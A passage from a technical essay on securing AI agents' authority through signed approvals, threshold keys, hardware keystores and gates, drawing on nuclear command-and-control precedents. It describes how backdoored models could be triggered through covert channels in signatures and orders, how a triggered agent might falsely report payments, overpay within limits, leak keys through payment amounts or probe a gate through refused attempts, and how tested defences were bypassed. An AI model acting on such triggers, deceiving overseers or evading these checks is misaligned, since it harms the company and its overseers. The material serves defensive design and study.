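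If the finance manager leaves, the successor should get a new key, not a copy of the old one. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* points out the less obvious danger that in banks, where a large payment may need two officers, careless delegation rules can give one person both keys. A director who stands in for the finance manager must therefore still count as only one approver.

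Any key holder can suspend a stolen key immediately. The gate checks the list of suspended keys before every order and rejects the order if the list is unavailable. It should go by when the order arrived rather than the date written in it, because a thief can backdate an order. Suspending a key must not reduce the number of approvals required, or a bad-faith signer could gain control by suspending colleagues.

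The gate records all of this in a hash-chained log. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes that each approval record include the result, the person who confirmed, the scope and the version of the policy in force. The version matters because someone could raise a limit, make a payment and then lower the limit again.

A log also has to show who did what. In the first version of *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording how a person's authorisation passes between agents, the issuer's key signs every step. The signature therefore proves that the issuer recorded the step, but not which agent took it. *Mandato* (2026), which has not yet been evaluated, proposes anchoring the log with regulated European trust services. An outside timestamp would make it harder for a bad-faith signer to disown an old order by claiming the key had already been stolen.

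### Three keys out of five

The gate can enforce a rule of three out of five by checking three ordinary signatures. Alternatively, the holders can use a threshold signature, a single signature that they can make only if enough of them take part. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies such a scheme.

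FROST divides a private key s using a polynomial f with f(0) = s. Holder i gets the share sᵢ = f(i). For a threshold of three, f has degree two, so any three shares determine it, while two shares are compatible with every possible key. With small numbers, take

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

The key is 7, and the first three holders have the shares 12, 23 and 40. Weighting the shares by 3, −3 and 1 recovers the key:

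3(12) − 3(23) + 1(40) = 7

The weights depend only on which holders take part. FROST does the same arithmetic modulo a very large prime.

The holders can sign without ever putting the key together. In the first round, each chosen holder picks two secret one-time numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and publishes commitments to them. In the second, a coordinator sends out the message and all the commitments, and each holder returns

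zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢc

Here λᵢ is the holder's weight, c is a hash that depends on the message, and ρᵢ ties the one-time numbers to this message and this group of signers. The weighted shares add up to s, so the sum of the zᵢ completes an ordinary signature under the group's public key.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one holder's share, independently of the others. The chance that the thief gets at least three of the five is

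10(0.05³)(0.95²) + 5(0.05⁴)(0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, the same calculation shows that fewer than three are available about 0.9% of the time. Requiring all five signatures would make theft even harder, but at least one holder would be missing 41% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each device is compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance that one malicious software update compromises all five devices, the thief's chance rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. A thief can also collect shares over the years, so the holders should replace all the shares from time to time and destroy the old ones.

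A holder who refuses to sign can delay a FROST signature, because everyone chosen for an attempt has to complete it. The coordinator must notice the refusal and start again with a replacement. Two of the five holders can therefore delay an order, but only three or more can block it.

FROST has two drawbacks for a company worried about bad faith. The finished signature looks like a single signer's, so it doesn't show which three people approved. Three separate signatures would take slightly longer to check but would identify them. Also, if a trusted dealer creates the shares, the dealer sees the whole key and could keep a copy. Connolly and colleagues also allow the holders to generate the key jointly, which avoids this.

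Holding a key share doesn't give someone the right to approve a payment. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) describes a company where two officers must approve a payment while technical staff hold the key shares. The payment is authorised only if enough officers approve it and enough staff sign it with their shares.

The gate also has to count the approvals, because models are bad at it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested models with approval rules and compromised signers. When the rule required one signer and the attacker controlled that signer, Claude chose the falsely approved action 40% of the time. In several kinds of case where the attacker couldn't have produced a valid approval, Nemotron still proposed protected actions 40–50% of the time. But Claude acted on only 0.8% of genuine approvals from two signers out of three.

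### What the approver sees

In FROST, the coordinator chooses the message, and the holders' own software has to check its contents. If all three screens show "pay invoice 17" while the holders are signing a transfer to a stranger, three signatures protect the company no better than one.

The danger is greatest when an agent requests a signature for an order it wrote, because it may also write the description that the approver reads. An injected instruction or a hidden trigger could make the agent pair a harmful order with a harmless summary. In *Agent Authenticator*, the approver's passkey signs a hash of the request. An ordinary passkey device doesn't display the text behind the hash, so the approver has to trust the computer screen. Software outside the agent should therefore generate what the screen displays from the exact bytes to be signed, and add warnings, such as "new account", from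 the company's records.

The approval must also apply only to the content the user approved. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) cites MCPoison, a 2025 vulnerability in a code editor that remembered approved tool settings by name. Once the user approved the settings, an attacker could put a malicious command under the same name without a new approval.

### A hardware keystore for agents

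Sambrook and Sovio's own design, published in August 2026, keeps the agent's signing key inside a hardware keystore, a device that produces signatures without ever releasing the key. This prevents leaks like the one at OpenClaw, an agent framework that lost private keys to an injected email in under five minutes. But a manipulated agent can still ask the device to sign the wrong document, so the design puts four layers of checks in front of it:

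1. Only registered agents can connect.
2. Each session stores the user's exact request and limits the number of signatures, to 15 in the tests.
3. Fixed rules check the tool, the number of signatures and, if possible, the document. When the user knows in advance what the agent should sign, software outside the agent registers the document's hash before the agent reads anything untrusted.
4. A language model judges whether the request fits what the user asked for. If nobody has registered a hash, or the agent has fetched outside content, a person must also approve. No answer counts as a refusal.

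The fifth layer is the device itself.

Sambrook and Sovio tested 12 combinations of task and attack four times on each of three models. Without the protections, 18.1% of the 144 attempts succeeded, and with them none did. A hash comparison will always catch a substituted document, so most of this result was predictable. The system also blocked none of the 20 legitimate tasks that the models attempted.

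The language model was a much weaker check on its own. It saw the document's file name, size and part of its hash, but not its content. The model stopped every attempt to replace "contract.txt" with "appendix_b.txt", but in 60 trials it stopped none when the substitute was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". A person whose approval screen shows only a file name would have much the same difficulty detecting a substitution.

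The tests didn't measure whether people would do better, because no person answered the approval requests. In the attack trials the requests timed out and counted as blocked, and in the harmless trials the software approved them automatically. A busy employee might have approved the plausible file name. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that too many requests can wear approvers down, but their prototype doesn't limit the number. It also doesn't protect its log against tampering.

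The hash registered in advance is probably the most useful part of the design, because it removes the need to ask anyone. It can't help with an instruction like "process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing", since the user doesn't yet know what the documents are.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear-armed states have had to separate these questions for decades, and the American system is unusually well documented.

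| Control | What it establishes | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The code on the president's card | The president, or a lawful successor, is giving the order | That the order is lawful or sane |
| Sealed codes in the launch crews' safes | The order came through the command system | Why the president gave it |
| Permissive action links, which are code locks inside warheads | Whoever arms the weapon has the code | That they should have it |
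| The two-person rule | No officer can act alone | That both officers are right to obey |

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a launch order reaches the missile crews. The president proves their identity to a command centre, usually at the Pentagon, which sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The crews compare its codes with the sealed ones. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys, so the other three crews could refuse without stopping the launch.

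The threshold therefore prevents a lone officer from starting a war, but it was never meant to restrain the president. Officers must refuse illegal orders, but a crew in a bunker cannot judge an order's legality and presumes that a properly authenticated one is lawful. Slate's *An unsung hero of the nuclear age* (2011) tells of Major Hering, who asked how a crew member could know that an order came from a sane president, and concludes that his question has no good answer.

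Most documented failures involve people and procedures more than broken codes. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his nuclear codes for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after he was shot. According to one former launch officer, Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles at 00000000 until 1977, though others say this was only a secondary code.

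In 2007 the US Air Force flew six live nuclear warheads across the country by mistake. Crews had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and all five checks failed. Five independent checks that each miss an error one time in ten should all miss it only once in 100,000, but Anderson's chapter concludes that people slack off when they expect others to catch mistakes. The same could happen at a company whose five key holders each assume that the other four have read the order.

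A human veto has also worked. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but three officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

AI agents differ from nuclear launch systems in four ways that weaken the comparison. An agent may request hundreds of approvals a day, while launch orders are extremely rare. An agent also often decides how to fulfil an order, whereas launch crews carry out a strike that planners have already specified. Copies of one model may all react to the same trigger, but Arkhipov could reach a different judgement from his captain. Finally, anyone who copies a model's weights can run them without the gate, because the gate sits outside the model. A permissive action link is deep inside the warhead, with mechanisms that disable the weapon if someone tampers with it.

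### Should anyone hold an overriding key?

An overriding key would let one person command a company's agents without the usual approvals. An executive or one of the model's developers could use it to act when the usual key holders are unreachable or compromised, and it would be clear who was responsible for the decision. But anyone who stole the key, or a holder acting in bad faith, could take control of every agent. Senior people at AI companies may already be able to bypass security and monitoring, and an overriding key would give them an official way to do so.

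The long dispute over the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike involves similar arguments. The main reason for leaving the decision to one person is that the president may have less than ten minutes to decide after warning of an incoming attack. *Worried about POTUS nuclear weapons authorization*, an Air University article, argues that critics overlook military training, culture and the chain of command. On the other side, lawmakers have proposed requiring Congress to approve any nuclear first strike, or the defence secretary to certify that the order is valid. Two security experts would also have the attorney general certify that it is legal, except during an enemy attack. Knight-Boyle objects that officials could lose time arguing over whether the exception applies, and that unelected officials would gain a veto over an elected president.

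The argument from speed is much weaker for AI agents, because few payments have to go out within ten minutes and a change to a model's training can almost always wait for three signatures. Stopping an agent may be urgent, though, which favours letting any one key holder stop an agent while requiring several to start or redirect one. Even a stop order can do harm, as the published string that halted Claude showed, so it should leave monitoring and logging on and alert the other key holders immediately.

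An executive may have the power of an overriding key without holding one. In the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump era sparks new debate about nuclear war authority* (2017), the head of US Strategic Command says he would refuse an illegal launch order. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, points out that the president could then replace the commander or the defence secretary. Similarly, a chief executive who can replace three of five key holders can eventually get any order signed. A developer who can change the gate's software doesn't need anyone's signature. Changes to the key holders and the gate should therefore need at least as many approvals as the most dangerous order, and perhaps a waiting period.

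### Disclosure and shared custody

A company that keeps an override can disclose which offices hold it, what it permits, how the holders can change and when anyone has used it. Disclosure wouldn't stop misuse, but customers and the board could object to the arrangement before an emergency. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes for the infrastructure used to build and run AI systems. Publishing the rules needn't help a thief if the keys stay secret. The nuclear states have published much about how their controls work, and Anderson's chapter reports that the benefits of public review outweighed the risks.

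The override should also be in the gate, where outsiders can inspect it, rather than in the model's weights, where it would be hard to distinguish from a backdoor.

Shared custody can give different groups different weight. In an example from Anderson's chapter, if a country's prime minister has been killed, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can arm a weapon. The unlock code is a point on a line, and each minister gets another point on that line, so two ministers can reconstruct the line and find the code. The line lies in a plane, and each general gets a point on the plane. Three generals, or two generals and a minister, can reconstruct the plane and find the code.

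That rule is designed to keep the weapons usable if people die. An AI company more worried about its leaders should require both insiders and outsiders to sign, for example two of three executives and one of two independent trustees. Each group could have its own threshold key, and the gate would require a signature from both groups. The next version of HDP is planned to let several people authorise an action together, but a company would still have to choose trustees whom the executives can't dismiss.

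Arms-control engineers faced a harder version of this problem when they designed sensors to detect secret nuclear tests. Each country suspected the other of hiding functions in the equipment, and either could disown a signed reading by claiming that an official had defected with the key. So the engineers designed the sensor to generate its key only after both sides had sealed it. Under several proposals, one side would also build more devices than it needed, and the other would choose some to take apart. An outside trustee could inspect a keystore or a gate in a similar way, but nobody can yet take apart a large model and show that it contains no hidden trigger.

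## Covert signals that survive authentication

An order with a valid signature may still contain a signal that the gate cannot recognise. Suppose a tamperer has trained the accounts agent's model to misbehave when it receives an order to pay exactly €1,437.19 to Birch, one of the company's suppliers. If the manager signs an order for that payment, every check passes and the gate delivers the trigger to the model.

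The manager might do this in bad faith or without knowing it. Malware on the manager's computer could choose details of the order that nobody looks at, and an employee who drafts orders for approval could choose others. A supplier also has some influence, because it sets its own invoice numbers and amounts. If Birch sends a bill for €1,437.19, an honest manager may sign an order that contains the trigger.

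### What the sender can vary

Anything in an order that the sender can choose and the model can observe may carry a signal.

| Part of the order | How it could carry a signal | How the company can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Settle" instead of "pay" | Take actions from a fixed list |
| Optional fields | A note that is sometimes empty | Remove the field |
| Nonce | A chosen value that looks random | Let the gate choose it and hide it from the model |
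| Timing | An order that arrives at 14:07 | Release orders at fixed intervals |
| Sequence | Birch before Alder | Sort the orders before release |
| Signature bytes | One valid signature in place of another | Remove the signature before the model reads the order |

Most of these covert signals are old techniques in computer networks. *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures* (Hartl, 2018) lists rarely used header fields, fields that hold random data, and packet timing and order as places to hide information.

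These signals can carry more information than they appear to. A manager can send ten orders in 10! = 3,628,800 different sequences, so the choice of sequence can carry log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing the second at which an order arrives within an hour adds another 11.8 bits. If the gate releases orders only every quarter of an hour, the model can observe only four possible arrival times per hour, which reduces the timing signal to 2 bits.

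In many schemes, the key and the message don't completely determine the signature, so a signer can hide a signal in it. The signature is the least obvious hiding place because it appears to be fully determined.

### Simmons's subliminal channel

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories found the problem while working on ways to verify a nuclear test ban. The country hosting a monitoring device wanted to read everything the device sent, to check that it contained only the agreed data. The device's owner wanted proof that the host hadn't forged the messages.

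The simplest example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) hides one bit. The sender secretly has two encryption keys. They turn the same message into different ciphertexts, but the host's decryption key recovers the original message from both. The sender uses the first key for a 0 and the second for a 1. A receiver who knows both keys can work out which one the sender used, while the host sees the message it expected. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

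In this version, each hidden bit doubles a forger's chance of guessing an acceptable ciphertext. Some digital signatures have room for a hidden message at no such cost. One is the ElGamal scheme, which uses a public prime p and a public base g. The signer has a private key u and publishes gᵘ mod p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a secret random number r that has no common factor with p − 1, and computes

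x = gʳ mod p

The signer then finds the y that satisfies

m = ux + ry mod (p − 1)

The signature is the pair (x, y). Different values of r give different valid signatures on the same message, so the signer can use the hidden message as r. Anyone who knows u can usually recover it:

r = (m − ux) / y mod (p − 1)

With small numbers, take p = 23, g = 5, u = 3 and m = 17. To send a hidden 5, the signer produces the signature (20, 9). To send a hidden 3, the signer produces (10, 3). Both signatures pass verification as approvals of message 17. Working modulo 22, the receiver computes (17 − 60)/9 = 5 in the first case and (17 − 30)/3 = 3 in the second.

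With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be about as long as the visible one. But the receiver needs the signer's private key to read it and could therefore forge the signer's orders, which matters little if the two are accomplices. *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) extended the work to the Digital Signature Algorithm, a US government standard.

### A rule that nobody can check

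An obvious remedy is to stop using random numbers. Ed25519, the scheme Weng and colleagues used for their signed instruction chains, computes r by hashing the private key together with the message. The same message then always gets the same signature, provided the signing software computes r this way.

The verifier can't tell whether it did. An Ed25519 signature has two parts:

R = rB and S = r + ca mod L

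Here B is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, L is a large prime, a is the secret signing key, and c is a hash of R, the public key and the message. With the public key A = aB, the verifier checks that

SB = R + cA

This equation holds for any r, and the verifier would need the private key to check that r came from the prescribed hash. Corrupted signing software can therefore put a hidden message in r, and an accomplice who knows the secret scalar a can recover it by computing r = S − ca mod L. Hartl puts the capacity at about 252 bits per 512-bit signature.

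A language model probably can't do that arithmetic while reading an order, unless it can run code. Hartl also describes a cruder method that is more of a concern for agents, because the receiver needs no key. The signing software tries different values of r until the signature shows a chosen pattern. Hiding b bits takes 2ᵇ attempts on average, so 8 bits take 256 attempts and 20 bits take about a million, which an ordinary computer could probably finish in less than a minute. A backdoored model could react to signatures that begin with particular characters, and a 20-bit pattern would appear by accident only about once in a million signatures.

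Hartl points out that an observer can detect the abuse if the same message appears with two different signatures. This is little help with signed orders, because each contains a new nonce, so no two are the same. An auditor could ask the software to sign identical bytes twice, but corrupted software could store its first signature and return it again. Someone with the private key could check r by recomputing it, but a hardware keystore that protects the manager's key from theft never releases the key.

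Hartl considers three ways for a signer to show that a signature hides nothing:

- The signer publishes a list of R values in advance and has to use them in order. This only moves the problem, because the signer can hide information in the list.
- A third party helps to make each signature, so the signer can't control r alone. This takes six messages per signature.
- The signer attaches a mathematical proof that r follows a fixed rule. Each proof takes up several megabytes.

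Hartl concludes that none of these is practical for most network protocols. The proofs might suit a company that signs a few dozen payments a day, though they also take a lot of computation.

There are also good reasons to keep randomness in signatures. A draft from the IRTF, the research counterpart of the internet standards body, discusses attacks that extract keys from deterministic signers by measuring the hardware or causing faults in it. It also warns that deriving the secret number deterministically is insecure when several parties sign together, so the key holders in a three-out-of-five scheme can't simply switch to a deterministic rule.

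Signatures designed to resist quantum computers can have far more room for hidden data. The US standard ML-DSA adds randomness by default, and *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding* (Idrassi, 2026) describes how to hide kilobytes of data in its signatures from everyone except a receiver with secret key material. One kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, more than 30 times the capacity of Ed25519. A company may have to move to such a scheme, so it shouldn't rely on small signatures to keep the channel narrow.

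### Exactly one valid signature

A signature scheme is unique if each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. The signer then has nothing to choose. RSA signatures can work this way. The signature σ on a message m has to satisfy

σᵉ = H(m) mod n

where n and e form the public key and H is a hash function whose output covers the whole range up to n. For a properly generated key, every number below n has a different e-th power, so only one σ fits. The common RSA-PSS format loses this property by mixing a random value into the message before signing, but Bohli and Steinwandt (2005), in *On Subliminal Channels in Deterministic Signature Schemes*, showed that a deterministic variant has no subliminal channel.

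*Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) shows why the difference between deterministic and unique signature schemes matters when an attacker replaces the signing software with a corrupted version. In a broad class of randomised schemes, the corrupted software can bias a single random bit per signature according to the secret key, and an attacker who collects enough signatures can reconstruct the key. The attack also works on some deterministic schemes, because users can't check that the software followed the rule for generating signatures. Unique schemes resist it because each message has only one valid signature.

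That protection holds only if the corrupted software always produces signatures that verify. Ateniese and colleagues discuss software that behaves correctly until someone asks it to sign one secret message, and then outputs the private key. Ordinary testing would almost never find this message. The signing software would have a backdoor and a trigger without any machine learning. A company can guard against this by having separate software verify every signature before it leaves the signing device and discard any output that fails.

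Uniqueness also doesn't stop the signer from varying the message. If corrupted software chooses the nonce, it can try a million nonces until the order's one valid signature begins with the right characters. The gate should therefore supply the nonce, and the order shouldn't contain other details the software can adjust unnoticed, such as an expiry time to the millisecond.

### Keeping the signature from the model

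More simply, the gate can delete the signature and the nonce after checking them, so the model never sees either. This works with any signature scheme, including ML-DSA, and the company doesn't have to trust the signer's random numbers.

NCS, the system by Weng and colleagues, mostly does this. The model receives only the verified contents of the hash-chained blocks, never the raw blocks. At the start, however, a request can arrive as plain text with the signature somewhere inside. The planner finds the signature using fixed parsing rules and falls back on a language model in unclear cases, so that model could see the signature before it is verified. Sending the signature in a separate field would avoid this.

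The first signed block is a larger gap because it contains the whole instruction in ordinary language, and the agents receive a description of the task based on it. Although the wording can't authorise an action, it can carry a trigger, which then arrives with a valid signature. NCS could reduce this risk by using fixed phrases to generate the description from the fields of the later blocks.

Deleting the signature protects only the model, because an accomplice who can read the original orders, perhaps in the gate's log, can still extract a hidden message from them.

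### How much a template can carry

Suppose the company has removed signatures, nonces and notes, and releases orders in a fixed sequence at fixed times. The manager can choose one of 40 templates, one of 20 payees and one of 100 amounts. The number of possible orders is

40 × 20 × 100 = 80,000

and each order can convey up to log₂ 80,000 ≈ 16.3 bits.

This number determines how often a trigger activates the backdoor by accident. If all orders were equally common and the company sent 200 a day, any particular order would appear about once every 400 days. In practice, some orders are much more common than others, so a tamperer can make accidental activation rarer by choosing a combination that the rules allow but nobody uses, such as a refund to the landlord.

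The capacity adds up over several orders. A series of n orders has 80,000ⁿ possible values, so it can convey 16.3n bits. Four orders carry 65 bits, just enough for a passphrase of five words from a list of 7,776. Sixteen carry 261 bits, enough for a 256-bit cryptographic key. The model has to see the orders together to combine them, so starting a new session for each one helps, but much less if the agent can look up past payments in the company's accounts.

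A free-text note can hide much more. A 200-character note that uses only letters and spaces can take 27²⁰⁰ forms, enough to encode 951 bits, but most of those forms would be gibberish. English contains roughly one bit per character, so a note that has to read naturally can hide about 200 bits, as much as 12 templated orders.

| What the manager can choose | Capacity per order |
|---|---|
| A note of 200 characters, with any letters and spaces | 951 bits |
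| A note of 200 characters in natural English | About 200 bits |
| Template, payee and amount | 16.3 bits |
| Template and payee, with the amount taken from company records | 9.6 bits |
| One of 30 unpaid invoices, with everything else taken from records | 4.9 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits |

Removing the note helps far more than any other step. Later steps remove less, since halving the number of payees removes only one bit. The channel's capacity can't reach zero while the manager still has a choice, because the same choice that tells the agent what to do can also activate a backdoor. This is true even if there is only one possible order, since the manager can still choose whether to send it.

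The company could also hide the payee and amount from the model. The gate would give the model placeholders, then fill in the real values itself. The model would see only which of the 40 templates applied, which is 5.3 bits of information. But without the payee and amount, the model contributes little to a payment. Weng and colleagues say that conventional workflow software is sufficient when the inputs are fully structured and no agent is involved. For the most dangerous orders, leaving out the model may be the best way to close the channel.

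### Triggers outside the command

These restrictions apply only to the order, which is usually a small part of what the agent reads. An invoice with 4,000 characters of ordinary English can hide about 4,000 bits, roughly 250 times as much as a templated order. The company can't impose its templates on every supplier, but it can use separate software to extract a few fields and withhold the rest from the agent. Restricting the order still makes it harder for an insider to send a hidden trigger to an agent that handles no outside documents, such as one that works on the company's own payroll.

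Some triggers need no sender. If a backdoor activates in a certain year, the company can hide the system clock from the model, but the model can still learn the year from dates in invoices and legitimate orders. In Weng and colleagues' example of a quarterly report, the signed instructions are to retrieve records for "Q1-2026". An honest employee who signs them also tells the model that 2026 has begun, and the agent can't retrieve the right records without knowing the period.

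The task itself can also be the trigger. A model could behave normally until someone asks it to prepare accounts for a particular company or to train its own successor. If the model has a secret loyalty that it can act on without a password, a signed order may give it the opportunity, however carefully the signature is checked.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are undetectable by any feasible amount of outside testing, so a model that passes inspection should still have narrow permissions.

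### Harm within the permissions

The gate stops a triggered model from paying a stranger when the order names Birch, whether the trigger came from an order, an invoice or the calendar. But the model can still do harm with actions that match the order.

Even an order that fixes every detail leaves the model some power. For invoice 17, a triggered model could:

- let the order expire, so that the company owes a late fee;
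- pay at the last possible moment every time;
- tell the manager that it has paid when it hasn't;
- raise a false alarm about the supplier.

The company can detect most of these by having ordinary software compare the agent's reports with the bank's records.

Orders that set limits leave room for larger losses. If the agent handles 40 orders a day and can overpay each by up to €100 without exceeding its limit, it can waste €4,000 a day, or €1 million over 250 working days. Each overpayment would look like a minor pricing difference. Comparing payments with invoices would catch this, but a limit on the daily total won't if the company sets it by adding up the individual limits.

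A triggered agent can also use its permitted choices to send information out. Suppose it pays a supplier in instalments and can choose the exact amount of each one. The cents alone have 100 possible values, or 6.6 bits, so the agent could leak a 256-bit key in 39 payments, and the supplier could read the key from its own bank statement. The company can prevent this leak by fixing the instalments in advance.

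The worst cases are permissions whose results nobody can specify beforehand. An order to fix a rounding error in the payment software must let the agent edit that software, and a triggered model could fix the error and add a security flaw in the same edit. The gate can restrict which files the agent changes, but it can't judge the code by comparing it with a signed template. The company would need an independent review and tests before using the new version, and a subtle flaw might get through both.

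### What refusals reveal

When the gate blocks a proposal, the agent usually finds out. In NCS, the planner receives the rejection and can try again while the same template is still active. This is useful when an uncompromised model has made a small mistake, such as leaving out an invoice number. But a hijacked model can use the same feedback to find the limits of its authority. It can propose a payment of €10,000, then €9,900, and keep lowering the amount until a payment is accepted. The refused attempts carry no penalty, and the accepted payment will be close to the largest theft the rules allow.

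Refusals can also carry a signal to the model. If a person approves or refuses each of 20 proposals, the pattern of decisions can convey up to 20 bits, more than a templated order. If the person can also choose among eight reasons for a refusal, each decision has nine possible outcomes and the maximum rises to 63 bits. An approver in bad faith could send a trigger this way without writing any text to the agent.

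A triggered model can also send signals out, by mixing permitted and forbidden proposals in a pattern that an accomplice reads in the gate's log. An outsider who cannot read the log may still notice a delay, since repeated refusals made agents much slower in the tests of NCS. For example, a supplier could compare how long different invoices take to process and learn which text has affected the model.

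Giving the same message for every refusal keeps the stated reasons from carrying a signal. If the gate also ends the session at the third refusal, the capacity of 20 proposals falls from 20 bits to 10.4, because only 1,351 patterns are possible instead of more than a million. A new session resets the count, so the company should also limit the number of sessions per order.

Ateniese and colleagues proved a stricter requirement for a related device, which replaces each signature with a randomly chosen valid one to destroy hidden messages. The device must shut down as soon as it receives an invalid signature. Otherwise, corrupted signing software could reveal the signing key bit by bit through a series of valid and invalid signatures.

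An equally strict payment gate would have the same weakness as AgentCap's trust score, because a supplier could stop the accounts agent by provoking a single refusal. A better gate would allow a few refusals per order and then pass that order to a person. The agent would continue with the other invoices in new sessions, so a supplier that provoked refusals would mainly delay its own payment.

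## How robustness has been tested

Evidence that an agent will resist misuse comes in three kinds. Researchers can prove that a gate never allows certain actions, attack a whole agent on a benchmark, or plant a backdoor in a model and study how the model behaves. The table shows how far each kind of evidence covers the four adversaries.

| Evidence | Outsider | Tamperer | Thief | Bad-faith signer |
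|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a gate | Yes, except for harm within the permissions | Yes, with the same exception | Only the limits on the stolen key | Only the limits on the signer's key |
| Benchmark attacks on an agent | Yes, for the attacks tried | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Tests on planted backdoors | No | Yes, for the triggers and behaviours planted | No | No |

### What a proof takes on trust

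*Agenra* (2026) describes a gate whose core is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The gate is meant to block calls that break the company's policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately, as a backdoored model might. But the proofs assume that the compiler works, that the application has described its tools and classified its sources correctly, and that the gate handles one call at a time. If someone has tampered with the supplier directory, the gate will follow its lookup rule correctly and still pay the wrong account. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao likewise treat AgentCap's policy and source labels as settings that people have to get right.

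Some gates work out what to permit from the user's latest message, which can fail in long sessions. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the software condenses the earlier turns into a summary that a model writes. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, all of which took the place of the user's request. A gate that reads its permissions from that place then gets them from text the model wrote. A gate that requires a signature would reject the summary, because nobody signed it.

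In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) ran a gate that rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. It also stopped 83 attempts to delete files outside a token's scope, including 34 that used symbolic links and would have passed a check of the written path alone. Leong calls this a test of correctness, not an estimate of robustness, because the checks give the same answer every time. Testing the code is still worthwhile, since a separate set of 473 attacks found one flaw, which Leong fixed.

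Leong's experiments also include a rare measurement relevant to the thief and the bad-faith signer. In 42 trials, the attacker held a valid token, and in 31 of them the agent deleted files within the token's scope, as the gate was designed to allow.

### Controlled Autonomy, layer by layer

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, a November study, measured what each layer of a gate adds. Their gate runs a request x only if

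A(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ V(x) ∧ (R(x) ≤ τ)

A(x) means the request carries a validly signed credential. P(x) means it meets four fixed rules, covering the requester's role, restricted data, the separation of one client organisation's data from another's, and the trust required for delegated requests. V(x) is attestation, a check that the program about to carry out the request is running unaltered code. R(x) is a risk score from 0 to 100, and τ is the highest score allowed, set at 75.

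One test used 2,000 artificial requests. Of these, 1,093 were attacks, 555 were requests that the gate should allow, and the rest were honest requests that exceeded the requester's permissions. The test compared six configurations.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Role permissions only | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| Roles and separation of organisations | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
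| Full policy and risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy and signed credentials | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy, attestation and simulated isolation | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Everything | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

Most of the improvement came from keeping organisations apart, which an ordinary access list can do. The rest of the policy blocked 25 more attacks but refused 26 legitimate requests, which is worthwhile only if an attack does much more harm than a refusal.

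Checking credentials blocked only eight more attacks, a gain of less than one percentage point. Six carried a signature made with the attacker's own key, and two carried a valid credential copied from another request. The gain was small because only 101 of the attacks involved bad credentials, and the other rules had already stopped 93 of those, mostly because they requested privileged tools or had low trust. With a different mix of attacks, the same check could have added anywhere from almost none to almost all of the attacks blocked.

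Attestation blocked the same eight attacks, because the generator had paired every bad credential with altered code. Ali and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the two faults occurred independently. Across ten generated sets, 92 such attacks got past the policy. Credential checks caught 61 of them, attestation caught 58, and the two together caught all 92.

The study can't show what isolation adds, because the prototype's "isolation" only processed the request within the same program and put no barrier around a compromised agent. The tests also didn't include stolen signing keys. An exact replay of an earlier request would have passed, because the prototype kept no record of used requests.

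About a quarter of the attacks succeeded with every layer on, including 57.9% of those that poisoned the agent's memory and 46.6% of the prompt injections. These requests were for permitted tools and data, so only the risk score could have stopped them. Lowering τ to 60 blocked 83.0% of all attacks but also blocked 18.6% of legitimate requests. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers generated the attacks, and they are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

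Ali and colleagues also tried a simpler gate on AgentDojo. It required every recipient to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and it allowed risky actions such as deletion only if the user had asked for them. To simulate an agent that obeyed the attacker completely, they submitted the tool calls that would carry out each attacker's goal. The gate blocked 523 of 588 goals (88.9%) and allowed all the necessary calls for 91 of 97 user tasks. The attacks it missed included phishing links sent to genuine colleagues. Neither test used a live model, so how an agent would react to the refusals is unknown.

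### When the attacker adapts

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed texts, but a real attacker can try a text, see what happens and revise it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with such adaptive attacks, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with over 500 participants. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

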